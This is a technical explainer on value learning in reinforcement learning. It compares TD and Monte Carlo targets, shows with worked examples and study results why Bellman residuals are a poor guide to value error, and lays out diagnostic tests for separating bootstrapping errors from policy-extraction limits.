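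Each method had only four training runs, so small differences in the tables are uncertain. Contrastive learning averaged 62% in the maze, with a standard deviation of 42 percentage points. Three runs at about 83% and one complete failure would give these figures. The gap between 3% for one-step TD and 79% for Monte Carlo is much more certain, because their standard deviations were only 2 and 4 points.

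### Judging robot attempts

Robot developers face the same choice of targets when they train a model to predict whether an attempt will succeed. In 2025, the company Physical Intelligence trained the value function for π*0.6, a general-purpose robot policy, on Monte Carlo targets, which are the returns observed in recorded episodes. This shows that Monte Carlo values are practical for a large robot policy, but not that TD would have done worse.

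*Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* used TD learning in September 2026. Its model, eVTA₀, predicts the probability of success from recent camera images and a description of the task. The target at the last step is the outcome, and earlier targets come from a target network that receives one more observation.

For LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks, the model learned from 1,600 attempts by an existing policy, of which 710 failed. The researchers also gave partial credit to failed attempts that resembled successful ones. They compared the model with others that estimate progress, including Robometer, which learns mainly from expert demonstrations. Robometer's training labels are based on how far through a demonstration each image appears, rather than on its own predictions.

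After fine-tuning on LIBERO, Robometer was better at giving higher scores to later images in a successful demonstration, with an average rank correlation of 0.98 compared with 0.84 for eVTA₀. The TD-trained model, eVTA₀, was better at separating successful attempts from failed ones, scoring 0.98 compared with Robometer's 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

We can't credit the better separation to TD alone, because the two models learned from different data and predicted different things. eVTA₀'s training data included hundreds of real failures by a robot policy. Robometer learned mostly from successes, plus some failures that the researchers produced by disturbing expert actions. Its labels also measure progress through time, which can increase even when an attempt is going wrong.

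A Monte Carlo version of eVTA₀ would use each attempt's final outcome as the target for every image in that attempt. With unlimited data and exact fits, both versions would learn the same success probabilities, so any difference between them must come from limited data or imperfect fitting.

Monte Carlo may well be competitive on LIBERO, because the outcome is either 0 or 1, so its variance can't exceed 0.25, and attempts last at most 480 steps. TD could still do better if many attempts pass through similar situations before some succeed and others fail.

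## How can one tell whether bootstrapping is at fault?

Training loss is a poor guide to why an agent trained with TD performs badly. It measures the distance between each estimate and a target that contains another of the learner's estimates, so it can be small when both are wrong. The loss also squares each residual separately, which discards its sign. A state's value error is the sum of the residuals from that state onward, so the signs are needed to tell whether the residuals cancel.

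### Two critics on a ten-step chain

Suppose two critics estimate values on a ten-step chain with no randomness or discounting. Critic A has a residual of +0.1 at every step. Critic B's residuals alternate between +0.3 and −0.3, starting with +0.3.

| | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared residual | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Value error at the first state | 1.0 | 0 |
| Value error at the last state | 0.1 | −0.3 |
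| Mean squared value error | 0.385 | 0.045 |

Critic A has a loss nine times smaller than critic B's, but its mean squared value error is more than eight times larger.

### Small residuals and large value errors

*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) shows that at γ = 0.99, the average size of the value error can be anywhere from about half to 100 times the average size of the residual. The ratio reaches 100 when every estimate is wrong by the same amount. For example, if every estimate is 100 too high, every residual is 1.

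This range assumes that the residuals cover every state and action the policy reaches. With incomplete data, the range has no upper limit. Suppose a dataset contains a single transition, from s₁ to s₂ with a reward of 0, and all later rewards are also 0, so both true values are 0. A critic that values s₁ at 99 and s₂ at 100 has zero residual on this transition, because 0.99 × 100 = 99. The same is true of any pair of values where the first is 0.99 times the second, including the correct pair, so we can't use the loss to tell them apart.

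The researchers tested this on five simulated robots. They evaluated a fixed expert policy, whose true values they could measure in the simulator, and trained networks with Bellman residual minimization (Baird's residual gradient method), fitted Q-evaluation (FQE, which is ordinary TD with a target network), and Monte Carlo regression. The table shows the average error size for a running robot after training on one complete trajectory of 1,000 steps.

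| Method | Residual | Value error |
|---|---|---|
| Residual minimization | 0.41 | 23.39 |
| FQE | 0.76 | 8.89 |
| Monte Carlo | 2.76 | 2.75 |

Monte Carlo had the smallest value error for all five robots. The test favored Monte Carlo because nothing was random, so its training targets were the exact values of the states tested.

The mismatch was larger when the data came from noisy versions of the expert. On the noisiest data for a humanoid robot, residual minimization had a mean squared residual of 0.07, but its value error was 63% of the average true value. FQE had a mean squared residual of 484 and a value error of 10%. Residual minimization can reduce its loss by changing the value of an unseen next action to fit the current estimate. FQE can't do this directly because it holds the target fixed during each update.

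Residuals don't reliably indicate value errors, even among critics trained by the same method. For FQE critics tested on slightly noisy data, the correlation between residuals and value errors was 0.85 for one robot and −0.90 for another. FQE's own training loss was no more reliable.

### Five tests

In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019) separated sources of error by giving Q-learning information it normally lacks, which they called "unit testing". The tests below also try to isolate one cause at a time, but most need only the recorded data.

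| Test | Result that points to bootstrapping | Result that points elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Compare predicted values with observed returns, for the behavior policy only | Predictions are too high or too low on average | Predictions match the returns, but the agent still acts badly |
| Plot value error against distance from the end of the episode | The error grows with distance | The error is just as large near the end |
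| Change n, holding all else fixed | The value error falls as n increases | The value error stays the same |
| Replace the maximum over actions with the recorded next action | Overestimates disappear | Overestimates remain, so unseen actions in the target aren't the cause |
| Refit the same network on Monte Carlo targets | The value error falls | The value error stays the same |

#### Comparing predictions with returns

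Recorded returns measure the value of the behavior policy. Q-learning estimates the value of a better policy, so its predictions should usually be above the average return, and this gap isn't an error. For a fair comparison, we can train a critic with SARSA, which estimates the value of the behavior policy, and compare the critic's predictions with returns from held-out trajectories.

Single returns vary too much to be informative. If they have a standard deviation of 10, the average of 400 independent returns has a standard error of 0.5, so an average gap of 3 is unlikely to be due to chance. If several policies collected the data, testing each one separately is best. Otherwise SARSA's values can differ from the average returns even when both are exact, as they did for the hall with two doors.

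#### Plotting error against distance

Critic A's error rises steadily from 0.1 at the last state to 1.0 at the first. One-step TD showed the same pattern on the combination lock. But Monte Carlo errors can also grow with distance from the end, because returns from earlier states include more random rewards. Plotting a Monte Carlo critic's errors on the same axes shows how much of the growth comes from bootstrapping. Averaging the signed errors also helps, because random errors cancel.

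Discounting flattens the curve because it gives distant residuals less weight. Leakage may not depend on distance from the end at all, since it starts wherever the network fails to distinguish two states. In a maze, a map of the errors is more useful than the curve.

#### Changing n

A fair test keeps the data, network, policy extraction and amount of training the same across methods. Xu and colleagues, for example, gave each method the same number of targets per update. Training should also continue until the estimates settle. Otherwise, longer targets may do better only because reward information reaches early states sooner.

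Bootstrapping may be at fault even if a longer target does worse, because a longer target also includes more of the mistakes in the recorded actions. On eight robot-arm tasks lasting 1,000 to 5,000 steps, Xu and colleagues found that average success fell from 53% with 100-step targets to 46% with 200-step targets. With HQL's gate, which cuts a target short at actions the critic rates poorly, targets of up to 200 steps reached 82%. They ran each method only once per task, but the result suggests that poor actions in the data were limiting success with the longer targets.

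This complication disappears when the critic evaluates the behavior policy. The recorded actions are then that policy's own, so their advantages average zero.

#### Replacing the maximum

Switching from Q-learning to SARSA removes unseen actions from the targets but keeps the bootstrapping. If the value error disappears, the choice of next action was the problem. If it remains, errors may still be accumulating from state to state, which we can check with the Monte Carlo refit. SARSA estimates a different policy's value, so lower estimates alone don't show that the maximum over actions was causing errors. In a simulator, we can compare each critic's estimates with the true value of the policy it evaluates.

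#### Refitting on Monte Carlo targets

Refitting the critic to Monte Carlo returns is the most direct test, provided both critics evaluate the behavior policy with the same network and data. If both make the same errors, the likely causes are the network, its inputs or a lack of data. If returns are noisy and data are scarce, the Monte Carlo critic may do worse even though the TD critic is biased. Repeating the comparison with more data helps separate noise from bias, because only the noise averages out.

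A variation is to start TD from the Monte Carlo critic. Jelley, Devlin and colleagues (2024) did this in *Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* and more than halved the training time of the offline methods they tested. To test for a bootstrapping problem, we could continue training that critic on SARSA targets. If its value error rises, TD is moving toward a worse solution. If the error stays low, an earlier TD run from random weights may have stopped too soon.

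For real robots, there is rarely a simulator with known values. *Robo-ValueRL*, a study from July 2026, instead scores critics on whether their estimates follow progress consistently, change smoothly and distinguish errors. It reports that the resulting ranking of critics matched success rates at inserting chips and taking blocks apart. These scores can help to choose a critic, but they don't identify the cause of its errors.

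### Is the policy to blame instead?

An agent can also fail even with a good value function, because its policy doesn't make full use of the values or it meets unfamiliar states. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, found that these problems often limited performance more than the value function did.

The researchers trained values with IQL, SARSA or contrastive learning in eight environments. None of these methods needs a policy while it learns values, so they could extract several policies from the same value function. AWR imitates recorded actions, with more weight on the better ones. DDPG+BC follows the gradient of the Q-values while staying close to the recorded actions. SfBC samples actions from an imitation policy and picks the one with the highest value. The researchers also varied the amount of data for the values and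 the policy separately, which took 15,488 training runs. The table shows average scores for two of the environments.

| Environment and value method | AWR | DDPG+BC | SfBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged robot, IQL | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Two-legged robot, SARSA | 94 | 193 | 125 |
| Large ant maze, IQL | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Large ant maze, SARSA | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the two-legged robot, changing the policy extraction method roughly doubled the score, while changing the value method made little difference. DDPG+BC did at least as well as AWR in 15 of the 16 combinations of environment and value method. One reason is that AWR can depend on very few examples, since a transition with weight e¹⁰ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with weight e².

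The exception was the ant maze, where trajectories are long, rewards are rare, and the value method mattered more. SARSA's failure doesn't show that bootstrapping is at fault, because IQL bootstraps too. IQL differs in favoring the better of the recorded actions, while SARSA evaluates the behavior policy.

To study unfamiliar states, the researchers let offline IQL agents continue learning online in six tasks. They measured how far each agent's actions were from an expert's on training states, on held-out states from the dataset, and on states the agent reached itself. In many tasks, online training brought the agent's actions closer to the expert's only on the states it reached itself, and the distance on those states also predicted performance best. The policies seemed to be about as good as they could get on familiar states. Distance from the expert's action is an imperfect measure, because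 a different action can be just as good.

A further experiment left the value function unchanged and adjusted each action during testing:

a ← a + β∇ₐQ(s, a)

Here β sets the size of the adjustment. This small step toward higher Q-values improved performance in many tasks, so the critic contained useful information that the policy wasn't using. Another check is to freeze the critic and change only how the agent chooses actions. If success rises sharply, the critic wasn't the only problem.

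#### Removing the policy's limits

In their 2025 work on horizons, Park and colleagues tried to remove these limits before testing the values. They used datasets up to 100 times as large as those in the 2024 study, left out test goals that might require generalizing beyond the data, and gave the agents exact positions instead of images. They also tried a more expressive type of policy. One-step TD still did badly on the long tasks. The more expressive policy didn't help, but longer targets did on three of the four tasks.

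Policy extraction still mattered. SHARSA chooses among sampled subgoals, and replacing this step with gradient-based methods, including DDPG+BC, the best extraction method in 2024, lowered its scores, especially on the button puzzles. A button is either on or off, with no states in between, so a gradient gives little guidance.

Xu and colleagues ran the opposite test, keeping the policy extraction method and changing the critic. With HQL's targets, the method QAM improved from 1% to 80% at arranging three cubes, and VGF, another method, improved from 28% to 90% in the giant ant maze. These scores include online training and cover one test goal per environment. They show that a better critic can greatly improve results without a change in the extraction method.

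Later work also treats both explanations as important. *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching* (2026) states that policy extraction is often the key factor in offline performance, but that value learning is still a key bottleneck for long tasks. *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates extraction into the model that proposes actions, the critic that scores them, the rule that selects one, and the number of candidates. If the model never proposes a good action, none can be selected, even with a perfect critic.

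### Finding where the values are wrong

Morimura's Error-Guided Bellman Calibration can help to locate an existing value predictor's errors by training a model to predict them. In the Monte Carlo version, the training target is G − V(s), where G is the observed return, so the model learns the negative of the value error. In the TD version, the target is r + γV(s′) − V(s), so the model learns the negative of the Bellman residual.

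An error model trained on Monte Carlo targets shows which values are wrong, while one trained on TD targets shows where the errors enter. On critic A's chain, a perfect error model trained on TD targets would output −0.1 everywhere. Trained on Monte Carlo targets, it would output −1.0 at the first state and −0.1 at the last. In the corridor where values leaked from a wall, the TD version would flag only the state at the wall, while the Monte Carlo version would show errors far along the corridor.

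Morimura uses the predicted errors only to group states for correction, which proved safer than adding them to the values directly. In a small artificial task with 100 transitions from the target policy, the original predictor had an error of 0.43. Adding the predicted errors directly raised it to 0.47, while correcting states by group lowered it to 0.36.

A simulation of marketing to customers tested how well different groupings of states separated large errors from small ones. For a neural network predictor, grouping states by predicted error reduced the spread of true errors within groups by 64%, compared with 36% for grouping by predicted value. The error model in these experiments learned from TD targets, so even a map of residuals helped to locate value errors.

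The errors that an error model finds don't necessarily come from bootstrapping. In Morimura's robot experiments, for example, the original predictor was a Monte Carlo regression on returns from a different policy. We could test for bootstrapping errors by training a TD critic and a Monte Carlo critic for the same policy on the same data, then fitting an error model to each. Bootstrapping is the likely cause in states where only the TD critic has large errors.
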